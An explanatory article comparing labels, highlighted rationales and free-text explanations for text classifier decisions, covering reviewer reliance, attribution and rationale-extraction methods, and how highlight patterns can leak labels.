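# Rationales versus labels as explanations of text classifier decisions

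## What a classifier can show the person who reviews its decision

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into fixed categories. It might separate spam from legitimate messages, supported claims from false ones, or threats from ordinary complaints. Online platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and companies use them to pick out the few messages in an inbox that need attention. Often a person makes the final decision. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes how this usually works on social media. The system immediately removes posts that it flags with high confidence, and trained reviewers handle the rest, along with posts that users report and appeals against earlier decisions. The cases that reach a person therefore tend to be the doubtful ones.

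A classifier can show a reviewer the label, the rationale, or both. The label is the category the classifier chose. The rationale is the part of the text offered as the reason for that label, and it usually appears on screen as a highlight.

In an invented example, a customer writes to a company's support address, "If the refund isn't here by Friday, I know where your office is." A classifier flags the message as a threat, and an employee has to decide what to do about it.

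### Five displays of one message

The employee's screen could look quite different depending on what the designers chose to show. Bold type stands for the highlight.

| Display | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Label only | The message, with "Threat" beside it and perhaps a score such as 0.91 |
| Highlight only | If the refund isn't here by Friday, **I know where your office is**. |
| Label and highlight | "Threat", and the message with the same words marked |
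| Tagged spans | "If the refund isn't here by Friday" marked as *condition*, "I know where" as *implied harm*, "your office" as *target* |
| Free-text explanation | "Threat. The customer sets a deadline and hints at turning up in person if the company misses it." |

Label-only classifiers are ordinary commercial products. The moderation service that OpenAI offers to developers returns an overall flag and, for each category of harm, a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. None of these fields identifies a passage in the text. A high score also does not mean that the offence is serious. Google Cloud's *ClassificationCategory*, the reference entry for a similar service, lists confidence and severity as separate fields. If the refund message scored 0.91 for threats, that would mean the model had fairly high confidence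 that it belonged in that category, but a mild threat can score as high as a frightening one.

The label shows the employee which rule the message may have broken. The employee still has to find the offending words, which is easy in a one-sentence message but tedious in a four-page complaint. The highlight marks those words but doesn't show which rule they may have broken. For example, "I know where your office is" could have been flagged as a threat, as harassment or as disclosing a location. A highlight can also reveal the label if it isn't designed carefully. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, built displays for people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. They marked the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, but did not show whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because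 that would have revealed the prediction.

An employee who sees both the label and the highlight has the rule and the passage, but still has to work out why the passage falls under that rule. The remark about knowing the company's address is threatening only because the first half of the sentence makes it a consequence of not paying, and the highlight in the table leaves that half out.

Tagged spans partly connect the decision to the wording of the post. In an example from Calabrese and colleagues, the post reads "immigrants are parasites". The display tags "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison, with a legend for the tags. They contrast this with a display that prints the violated rule next to the post. The rule gives a reason why such content is forbidden, but it would be the same for any other post in the category.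 Following earlier work, Calabrese and colleagues say that an explanation of abuse should include the writer's intent, the abusive words and the target. A sufficiently detailed label can cover intent and target, and a highlight adds the words.

That list works less well for abuse that is only implied, as in the refund message, because the evidence may not lie in the exact words. A free-text explanation has an advantage here because it can include information that the input does not. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example from a dataset of sentence pairs. One sentence has a racing dog running on a track, the other has it running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". Highlighting "track" and "yard" would leave the reader to work out the reason, whereas the free-text explanation says that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. This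 freedom is also a weakness, because a model can write a sensible sentence about the refund message that has no connection with how the classifier reached its label.

### A correct label and a warranted action

The employee has to decide whether the label is correct, meaning whether the message meets the company's definition of a threat. They also have to decide whether anyone should act on the message by replying, warning the front desk, closing the account or calling the police.

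Even whether the label applies depends on how the rule is worded. OpenAI's category "harassment/threatening" covers harassment that also includes violence or serious harm towards any target. A reviewer could reasonably decide that a hint about an office address falls outside that definition but would be covered by a rule that mentions intimidation.

Even when a label is correct, the reviewer still has to decide what to do. Fein and Vossekuil (1998), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, a guide for American police, drew on a study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 assassins and attackers had communicated a direct threat to the target beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of the 83 had made a direct threat to the target or to a law enforcement agency.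 Fein and Vossekuil write that people who make threats usually do not pose a threat. They do not recommend ignoring threats, because a prompt response may have stopped some people from acting. The counts cannot show how often people who write threats go on to attack, because the study started from attackers, and people who target public figures are a poor model for customers awaiting refunds. The study does support treating "this is a threat" and "this person is dangerous" as separate findings.

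The National Threat Assessment Center's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a US Secret Service guide, likewise calls for corroboration from the individual, people who know the individual, and records. Institutions also grade threats. Under the University of Arkansas at Little Rock's policy, a threat is low-level if it is vague and indirect, and medium-level if it is more concrete and suggests some thought about how to carry it out, perhaps with a general indication of place and time. The refund message is indirect but mentions a day and a place, so two careful people could agree on the label but grade the threat differently.

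A highlight mostly helps the reviewer answer the question about the label. Highlighting words cannot show whether the company actually owes the money, or whether this customer has written before or already come to the door, because those facts are not in the message.

### Dispute, debug and advice

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, name three uses for a highlight, including dispute and debugging. The customer whose account the company has closed could dispute the decision by objecting that it should have taken the word "refund" into account, or by accepting the marked words and arguing that they do not amount to a threat. A developer can use the highlight on a wrongly flagged message to debug the model, and the repair depends on where the highlight falls. If it falls on "Friday", the model relied on the wrong part of the text;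 if it falls on the remark about the office, the model used the right part but misclassified it.

Advice is the use closest to the employee's position. Someone who does not yet know the right answer can trust the model and learn from the highlight which part of the input matters. Or they can compare the highlight with their own idea of what should matter and adjust their trust in the model. For example, a highlight on commas and stop words would be a reason to doubt the model.

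Jacovi and Goldberg dislike the word "rationale" because it suggests a human-like intention behind the selection. Formally, a highlight is only a mask that assigns each word a one or a zero, together with the claim that the words marked one were important to the decision. But people may take the marked words for a summary, which contains everything the model needed before it decided, or for evidence, which supports a decision already made and implies nothing about the rest of the text. The yellow background looks the same in both cases. An employee who takes "I know where your office is" for a summary has some reason to skip the clause about the refund, but ought to read it if they take the highlight for evidence.

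### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether any of these uses works depends on a distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the classifier flags the message because it has learned that messages containing "refund" and a weekday tend to come from angry people, while a separate component highlights the remark about the office because human annotators usually mark such remarks. The highlight would be very plausible but unfaithful.

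*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, particularly where the explanation has legal consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg also see pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem, because the person reading the explanation wants to understand the decision and has not asked to be persuaded of it.

If the marked words really are threatening, they help the employee judge whether the label is correct, even if they aren't what led the classifier to it. But sensible-looking highlights that misreport the cause give the employee no reason to trust the classifier more on the next message. They also don't help a developer or a customer with a grievance.

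Researchers cannot directly measure how faithful an explanation is. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use indirect measures based on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary by task and model.

### Following the system too often or too seldom

Explanations also change what people do, and the terms for describing this come from research on advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, behaviour that an observer can record. Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

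A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between accepting correct labels and rejecting wrong ones. A classifier flags 100 messages as threats, and 80 of those labels are correct. Reviewer A accepts 95% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 90% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 76 | 72 |
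| Right labels rejected (underreliance) | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong labels accepted (overreliance) | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 6 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 84 |
| Labels accepted in all | 90 | 80 |

Reviewer A follows the system more than reviewer B and gets fewer decisions right. Suppose B receives a new screen with persuasive highlights, finds the labels more convincing, and starts to behave like A. B might well report more trust on a questionnaire. But B would gain 4 correct decisions where the label is right (5% of 80) and lose 6 where it is wrong (30% of 20), for two fewer correct decisions overall.

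If a share *p* of the labels is right, and the reviewer accepts a fraction *a* of the right labels and *b* of the wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). When *p* is 0.8, a more persuasive display improves accuracy only if the increase in *b* is less than four times the increase in *a*. When *p* is 0.95, the limit is nineteen times. An aid that makes reviewers accept more labels will therefore tend to improve accuracy in tests with a very accurate classifier, but can reduce it with a mediocre one.

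The overall rate at which a person accepts a system's recommendations is weak evidence of how accurate that person's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. That person's accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override. Someone who always follows the system is exactly as accurate as the system, whose accuracy in the invented example is 80.

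Reviewer B makes fewer mistakes than A but dismisses eight real threats, twice as many as A. A is therefore the better reviewer if overlooking a threat is more than one and a half times as bad as acting on a harmless message. Neither reviewer sees the threats that the classifier failed to flag.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts a case as overreliance only if the person first decided correctly, then received wrong advice and changed their mind. This excludes cases in which the reviewer would have made the same mistake unaided, which may include some of A's 14. Applying the definition requires recording the person's decision before they see the label. That is awkward in a moderation queue, where messages often appear because they were flagged.

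### Evidence for choosing a display

Mathematical results can establish how much a highlight can reveal about the label to any reader, but not whether readers notice. Some automatic tests check faithfulness indirectly by running the classifier again on the marked words alone, or on the text without them. Others compare the marked words with passages that human annotators chose, which measures plausibility, as Wiegreffe and Marasović explain. A highlight can do well on all of these tests without anyone having used it to make a decision.

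That requires experiments with people, and the design of the experiments determines what researchers can conclude. Showing people only the passage reveals how much they can judge from it without the rest of the text. To find out whether a highlight adds anything to a label, an experiment has to vary the two separately, because comparing a message that has neither with one that has both cannot show which made the difference. The measure matters too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies record only whether person and system together do better than the person alone. Reviewers A and B would look almost identical on such a measure, despite making quite different mistakes.

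The choice of participants also matters, and 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. An employee who reads angry mail every day may get less from a highlight than a newcomer does, or may make better use of it. Finding out requires experiments with such employees. Descriptions of working systems are good evidence of what designers thought worth showing, but product documentation rarely includes a comparison with the display they rejected.

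## How the supporting passage is extracted

Post hoc attribution scores the words of a message by their influence on an existing classifier's decision. A select-then-predict model first picks a passage, then classifies the message from that passage alone. Developers can also train a model on passages that people have marked, or ask a language model to quote its evidence. These approaches differ in whether the label or the passage comes first, and in how much accuracy the developer gives up.

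### Scoring the words of a finished classifier

The simplest method is deletion. A program removes a phrase from the message, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. Suppose the classifier gives the refund message a score of 0.91 for "threat". With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Phrase removed | Score for "threat" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | |
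| "If the refund isn't here" | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| "by Friday" | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| "I know where" | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| "your office is" | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The program then needs a rule for turning these numbers into a highlight. Different rules can produce different highlights from the same classifier and scores. If the program marks the top two phrases, the employee sees "I know where your office is" in bold. If it marks every phrase whose removal lowers the score by at least 0.10, the highlight also includes "If the refund isn't here", so the employee can see that the remark is conditional.

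*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compares selecting a fixed number of words with selecting words by a score threshold. It uses HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which several annotators marked the words that justified their label. The threshold generally matched the annotators' marks better, apparently because it let the number of selected words vary with the post.

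Deleting one phrase at a time gives misleading scores when phrases affect the score jointly. Suppose removing the whole refund clause lowers the score by 0.31, to 0.60. Removing each half separately produces falls that add up to only 0.16, because the remaining half still makes the remark sound like a consequence. Repetition causes the same problem. If the customer had also written "I know where you live", removing either remark might barely change the score, so both would look unimportant.

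Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging each part's effect on the score over every order in which the parts can be added. Suppose the classifier scores an empty message 0.05, the refund clause alone 0.15, the office remark alone 0.60 and the full message 0.91. The office remark raises the score by 0.55 if it comes first and by 0.76 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.655. The refund clause adds 0.10 or 0.31, which averages 0.205. The two values add up to 0.86, the difference between the scores of the full message and the empty one. Scoring the message's 13 words separately would require more than six billion orders, so practical versions use a random sample. SHAP is the best-known set of tools for estimating these values.

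LIME, a tool from 2016, deletes many random combinations of words, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum with one weight per word. Each weight serves as that word's importance score.

Gradient methods need fewer runs of the model. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and these methods calculate the rate at which the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) describes a refinement called integrated gradients, which adds up these rates over a series of inputs that gradually turn a neutral text into the real one.

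Designers have also used attention weights, which govern how much each position in the text draws on the others. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, already computes these weights. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, warn against displaying them as a heatmap over the words. The network's numbers at the position of "office" may already include information from "refund" and "Friday", so a high weight there does not show that the word "office" mattered.

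Different tools can highlight quite different words in the same message, even when the classifier is the same. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* reports how closely the word rankings from different methods agree, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Attention and one gradient method had an agreement of about 0.45. LIME's agreement with attention and the gradient methods was around zero or slightly negative.

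All of these methods explain a label that the classifier has already chosen. They don't change the classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. However, they take extra computing time, and nothing guarantees that the highlighted passage is faithful to how the classifier made its decision.

Mask optimisation belongs to the same family, but it searches for the best highlight as a whole instead of deleting words one at a time. In Brinner and Zarrieß's version, MaRC, each word gets a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word, 0 replaces it with a blank filler that the classifier has learned to ignore, and values in between blend the two. An optimiser adjusts all the values together until the kept text produces the label and the removed text does not, with a penalty for keeping too much.

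To avoid scattered words, MaRC gives each word *i* a weight *w* and a reach σ, and computes the mask value of word *j* from its neighbours as well as itself:

mask(*j*) = sigmoid( Σ *w*(*i*) · exp(−(*i* − *j*)² / σ(*i*)) )

The sigmoid maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If "know" has a high weight and a long reach, the highlight also includes "I" and "where". Brinner and Zarrieß argue that a rationale should include context because "not" changes the meaning of "good", and a reader needs the surrounding words even to confirm that there is no "not". The search takes two to three minutes per text on a standard BERT model (a widely used transformer). That might be fast enough for auditing a disputed decision, but hardly for a busy moderation queue.

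### Choosing the passage before the label

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the select-then-predict model from which most later work starts. It has two neural networks. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection, and the program then draws a yes or no for each word. The predictor receives only the selected words and produces the answer. Nobody shows the selector which words are right. It learns only from whether the predictor gets the answer right and from two penalties:

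cost = (prediction − correct answer)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected)

The second penalty discourages broken-up selections. On the refund message, "I know where your office is" has a total penalty of 6λ₁ + λ₂, for six words and one switch. The scattered words "refund", "know" and "office" have a total penalty of 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. If the predictor does equally well with both, training favours the unbroken phrase whenever λ₂ is more than 0.6 times λ₁. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂, and so partly decides what the highlight looks like.

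Such a model is difficult to train. The 13 words of the refund message allow 8,192 different selections, and a review of 145 words, about the average length in Lei and colleagues' data, allows more than 10⁴³. The program cannot try them all, so it has to sample. But neural networks are normally trained by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and sampling interferes with this. Each word is either selected or not, and a tiny change in its probability of being selected usually leaves the sampled selection unchanged.

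Lei and colleagues got round this with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient by sampling. The program draws several selections, computes the cost of each, and shifts probability from higher-cost selections to lower-cost ones. The gradient of the expected cost is the average of cost(*z*) · ∂log *p*(*z*)/∂θ over selections *z*, where θ stands for the selector's parameters. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely from one sample to the next.

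The model was tested on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. When it selected 14% of the words for appearance, 96.3% of them were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention-based method. This test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) also points out that each aspect in these reviews is often covered by a single sentence with a clear opinion, so a selector can do well just by finding the topic.

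Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that can also land in between. For each word the selector outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*. The program draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes

*k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*b*))^(1/*a*)

It then stretches *k* to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With *a* and *b* both 0.5, drawing *u* = 0.1 gives exactly 0 (leave the word out), 0.5 gives 0.575 (keep it faintly) and 0.8 gives exactly 1 (keep it). All the randomness is in *u*, which does not depend on the selector, so we can calculate how a small change in *a* or *b* would alter the result, using what is called a reparameterised gradient. Bastings and colleagues call the distribution HardKuma.

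HardKuma also has a formula for the probability that a word gets exactly 0, so training can aim for a chosen highlight length. Lei and colleagues had to adjust λ₁ by trial and error. On the palate ratings, 80.2% of the words their method selected fell in the right sentences, compared with 89.8% for HardKuma. Both methods selected 7% of the text.

Both methods train the two networks together, which Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe as a chicken-and-egg problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible selections to learn the task. Jain and colleagues found that both methods tended to end up selecting either the whole text or nothing. Their alternative, FRESH, avoids joint training:

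1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use any attribution method to score the words.
2. Turn the scores into a passage, either by taking the top words or by taking the unbroken stretch with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on these passages alone, and use only this one for the final label.

The scores in step 1 do not have to be faithful, because the final classifier sees only the extracted passage. The passage is therefore a faithful account of the text that classifier used. This guarantee applies only to the final classifier, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the passage does not show why the extractor chose it or how the classifier used the words in it.

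The three methods were compared on five tasks, with BERT models used throughout. The figures below are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every category equally and has a maximum of 1. The percentages are the share of the text that the final classifier received.

| | Sentence sentiment (20%) | News topics (20%) | Clinical trial results (10%) | Film reviews (30%) | Reading comprehension (20%) |
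|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| REINFORCE selector | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| HardKuma selector | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |
| FRESH | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost one point on film reviews and nine on single sentences. The sentences average 17 words, so a fifth of one is three or four words, while 30% of a film review is more than 200. Short messages like the refund complaint may therefore be the worst case for this kind of model.

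The table shows the best variant of each method on each task, which favours FRESH because it had four variants and the others two. The comparison is probably also unfair to HardKuma, which Bastings and colleagues designed for an older type of network. Jain and colleagues suspect that blanking out words disrupts the training of transformers. It is clearer that REINFORCE is unstable. On sentence sentiment, its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random starting point, while the best variant of FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

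All three methods produce the final label after selecting the passage. But the selector has already processed the whole text, and FRESH takes its scores from a model trained to predict the label, so the choice of words can carry a hidden hint about the answer.

### Accounting for the text left out

Yu and colleagues describe an extreme case of such a hint. Suppose the selector highlights the first word of every threat and the last word of every harmless message. For the refund message, the employee would see "If" in bold. The predictor could be right every time by checking whether the word came first or last in the message. The highlight would be short, unbroken and enough for the predictor, but useless to the employee.

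Their remedy is a third network, which learns to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. Training rewards the selector for helping the predictor and for making this adversary fail. The selector's training objective includes a penalty of max(*L*ₚ − *L*꜀ + *h*, 0), where *L*ₚ is the predictor's error, *L*꜀ is the adversary's error and *h* is a margin. The penalty is zero only when the adversary's error exceeds the predictor's by at least *h*. A selector that marked only "If" would leave the office remark for the adversary to use, so its penalty would be large.

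Carton, Mei and Resnick had independently proposed a similar three-network design in 2018 to find personal attacks in social media posts. That is close to the employee's task, and a moderator has reason to want every abusive passage marked, not just enough to justify the label.

Yu and colleagues also tried a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then picks words to support it. They tested both selectors, with and without the adversary, on short descriptions of how a beer looks. The highlights averaged eight words.

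| | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Original selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original selector with adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-first selector | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-first selector with adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A classifier with the full text scored 87.1%. The label-first selector almost matched it, but the words it left out were nearly as informative as the words it selected. It was probably encoding its own prediction in the words it selected and leaving out most of the evidence. On longer reviews, only 68% of its selected words fell in the sentences that annotators had marked, compared with 86% for the original selector. With the adversary, the label-first selector also reached 86%.

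Even with the adversary, the leftover words predicted the label far better than chance, so the highlights were still incomplete. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection meeting all their conditions is the best possible solution to the training problem, but they don't prove that training will find it.

With the label-first selector, a provisional label comes before the passage and the official label comes after it. When trained with an adversary, this selector lost less accuracy than the original one. On the longer reviews, with 10% of the words selected, it scored 86.2%, compared with 82.1% for the original selector and 87.6% for the full text.

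### Newer ways to train the selector

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses a single network as selector, predictor and adversary. The network learns to classify full texts and, in the same pass, produces a mask for each possible label using the MaRC formula. During training, the program applies the mask for the correct label and runs the kept text and the removed text back through the network. It then adjusts the masks so that the kept text supports the label and the removed text does not. These extra runs never train the network to classify masked text. The masks blend words smoothly with filler, so training needs no sampling.

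The label does not depend on the mask, and the model classified texts at least as well as an ordinary classifier. On film reviews it reached an F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.965 for the ordinary classifier, 0.930 for a selector and predictor, and 0.955 for the version with an adversary. On abstracts about invasive species it scored 0.777, against 0.776 for the ordinary classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gains to chance variation between training runs. Training takes longer, but producing a highlight adds almost no time, whereas MaRC takes minutes.

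Separate masks would show the employee which words counted towards each label in the refund message, which a classifier might flag both as a threat and as disclosing a location. Brinner and Zarrieß also regard their highlights as more faithful, because the highlights explain the classification instead of dictating it. But the classifier receives the whole text, so this design loses the guarantee that FRESH offers, and the highlight is again an estimate of what mattered.

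Dai and Goebel kept the select-then-predict design and addressed the chicken-and-egg problem by first training a large teacher model to select and predict. A smaller model then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for selecting each word and assigning each label, while also training on the correct answers. The selector makes yes-or-no choices, but the training procedure treats them as smooth probabilities when it computes gradients. A "temperature" setting keeps these probabilities away from 0 and 1 at first, then moves them closer to 0 or 1 as training goes on.

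On film reviews, the large model's accuracy was 91.2% with a tenth of the text and 91.4% with the full text. With the shortened text, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 86.3% without a teacher but rose to 89.2% with one. The full-text version had no teacher, so this rise doesn't show that using less text improved accuracy. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same teacher. The loss also depends heavily on the task. In the same paper, a large image model lost 11.7 percentage points when it sorted pictures into 20 categories using about 15% of each picture.

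### Learning from passages that people marked

In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko proposed that annotators also mark the words that justify each label, so that a classifier could learn from both. Their annotated film reviews became a standard test set. According to Brinner and Zarrieß, the original marks cover 7.2% of the words on average, while a later team's more thorough marks cover 31.4%. A model trained to imitate annotators will therefore also learn how much text they mark.

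One way to use the marks is to penalise a classifier when its attribution scores differ from them. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* adds to the normal training loss the average of (*s* − *r*)² over the words, where *s* is the word's attribution score and *r* is 1 if annotators marked the word and 0 otherwise. On HateXplain, macro F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.84 at best. The new classifier also wrongly flagged fewer posts that mentioned identity groups, though not for every group.

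The largest test of whether such marks are worth the effort comes from medicine. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) draws on 99,125 passages that specialists had marked in cancer pathology reports. The task was to identify which of 69 possible sites in the body the cancer started in. Metzner and colleagues added either about 97,000 marked passages or the same number of newly labelled reports to a training set of about 87,000 reports.

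| Training data | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, model with extra attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports plus marked passages | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports plus more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Marked passages only | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Reports with marked passages removed | 88.1% | 90.0% |

Metzner and colleagues conclude that a team that wants accuracy should label more documents. The comparison equalizes the number of items but not the work, since labelling a new report means reading nearly 600 words. Metzner and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that collecting the label and the passage at the same time gives the best value.

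The last row of the table shows a more surprising result. Removing the specialists' passages from the training reports made hardly any difference, so the classifier could learn the task from other parts of the text. Those passages may be excellent reasons for a doctor even if the classifier doesn't rely on them. The poor result for passages alone is less informative, because those models trained on snippets of about 14 words but had to classify full reports. FRESH, by contrast, trains and tests on the same kind of passage.

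Human marks used this way affect only training. The finished classifier still labels the full text first, then needs an attribution method to produce a highlight. Accuracy rises slightly or stays the same, and the main drawback is the time annotators spend marking text.

### Language models that quote or write reasons

A developer can also ask a language model for a label and a supporting quotation. The order matters because the model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on what came before. If the label comes first, the quotation justifies a choice the model has already made. If the quotation comes first, it can influence the label, but the model can still use the rest of the message. Neither order guarantees, as a select-then-predict model does, that the label depends only on the quoted passage.

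The model may also misquote. A program can catch this by searching for the quotation in the source, ignoring trivial differences such as double spaces. Metzner and colleagues applied a similar check to their human specialists' highlights, keeping only those that matched text in the report. If a model quoted the refund message as "I know where you work", the search would find no match. But a quotation can pass this check and still mislead. If the customer had written "I know where your office is, so I can collect the cheque myself", quoting only the first six words would be accurate but give the wrong impression.

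Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, avoided misquotation by having a model choose among existing sentences. The team, which includes staff of New York City's medical examiner, wanted to predict from an investigator's report whether a death was an overdose. Experts supplied a list of relevant variables, such as a history of opioid use or injection equipment at the scene. Three large language models judged whether each sentence was evidence for each variable, and the team trained a much smaller model on the majority judgments to do the extraction. Its output resembles tagged spans because each sentence comes with the variable it supports.

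The training data were rough: agreement among the three models was only 0.36, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Expert corrections raised the extraction F1 from 0.60 to 0.68.

A second language model then made the prediction. Gupta and colleagues tried two, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, with different inputs, and also had each model write its reasons and the label in one go. The figures are macro F1:

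| | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Report and extracted sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| Report only, with written reasons | 0.779 | 0.768 |

Using only the extracted sentences lowered Llama's score by three points and Qwen's by almost nothing. Adding the sentences to the full report improved both models' scores, but a model that has the full report may base its decision on something outside them. Having the models write reasons lowered Llama's score by three points and made little difference to Qwen's. Those reasons were stock statements such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene", so the result may not apply to models that explain their decisions in their own words.

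Extracting sentences before predicting also lets a person correct them before the model uses them. In one case, the model extracted a mention of past drug use and a sentence showing that the drug was marijuana, and correctly predicted no overdose. In another, it extracted the family's statement that the person was not known to use drugs, and missed an overdose. An expert who checked the sentences before the prediction could have corrected the second selection, whereas a highlight produced after the label would have shown the mistake only after the model had made it.

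## Formal results on how a highlight can carry the label

Suppose the employee's screen shows "Threat" beside the refund message, with "I know where your office is" in bold. A system that highlights something in every message it flags will do so whether the label is right or wrong, so the presence of a highlight is no extra evidence that the label is right. The employee can learn more only from the highlighted words themselves and from how the system picked them.

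A highlight on this message consists of 13 yes-or-no choices, one for each word, while the label "threat or not" is only one. The highlight therefore has more than enough choices to encode the label in ways unrelated to what the marked words mean.

### Codes in the pattern of highlighting

In a select-then-predict model, the label should depend on the meaning of the selected words, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nothing guarantees this. They use the term Trojan explanation for a highlight that carries information in a form its reader would not expect. One example is the code Yu and colleagues described, which marks the first word in every threat and the last in every harmless message. The number of marked words could also encode the label, as could the punctuation among them, with commas for one label and full stops for another.

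To see whether real models leave such traces, they trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without the words. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. A dash means they could not get training to converge.

| | Chance | REINFORCE selector | HardKuma selector | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
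| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Clinical trial results | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup topics | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Product reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

The highlight pattern alone predicted the label better than chance in every case, though for the REINFORCE selector on clinical trials the margin was only about a tenth of a point. On four of the six tasks, the pattern was less predictive for FRESH, which trains its parts separately, than for the other models.

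As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that any predictor used the pattern. Some of the signal may also have nothing to do with how the models chose the words. For instance, the pattern reveals a text's length, and stories on one topic may be shorter than stories on another. Their other test has a better control. They counted punctuation marks, capital letters and words in full news stories and in the highlights. Counts from the full stories predicted the models' decisions 41.4% of the time, and counts from the highlights predicted them 43.3% to 47.7% of the time. The highlights contain less text than the stories, so the gain probably comes from how the models chose the words.

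Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give an extreme example, which they admit they cherry-picked: a positive beer review in which the entire highlight was a full stop. Full stops are no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. But if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive reviews, a full stop in the highlight does predict "positive". The predictor learns this, which in turn trains the selector to pick them this way more often. This can happen even when the data is clean, because the selector creates the correlation.

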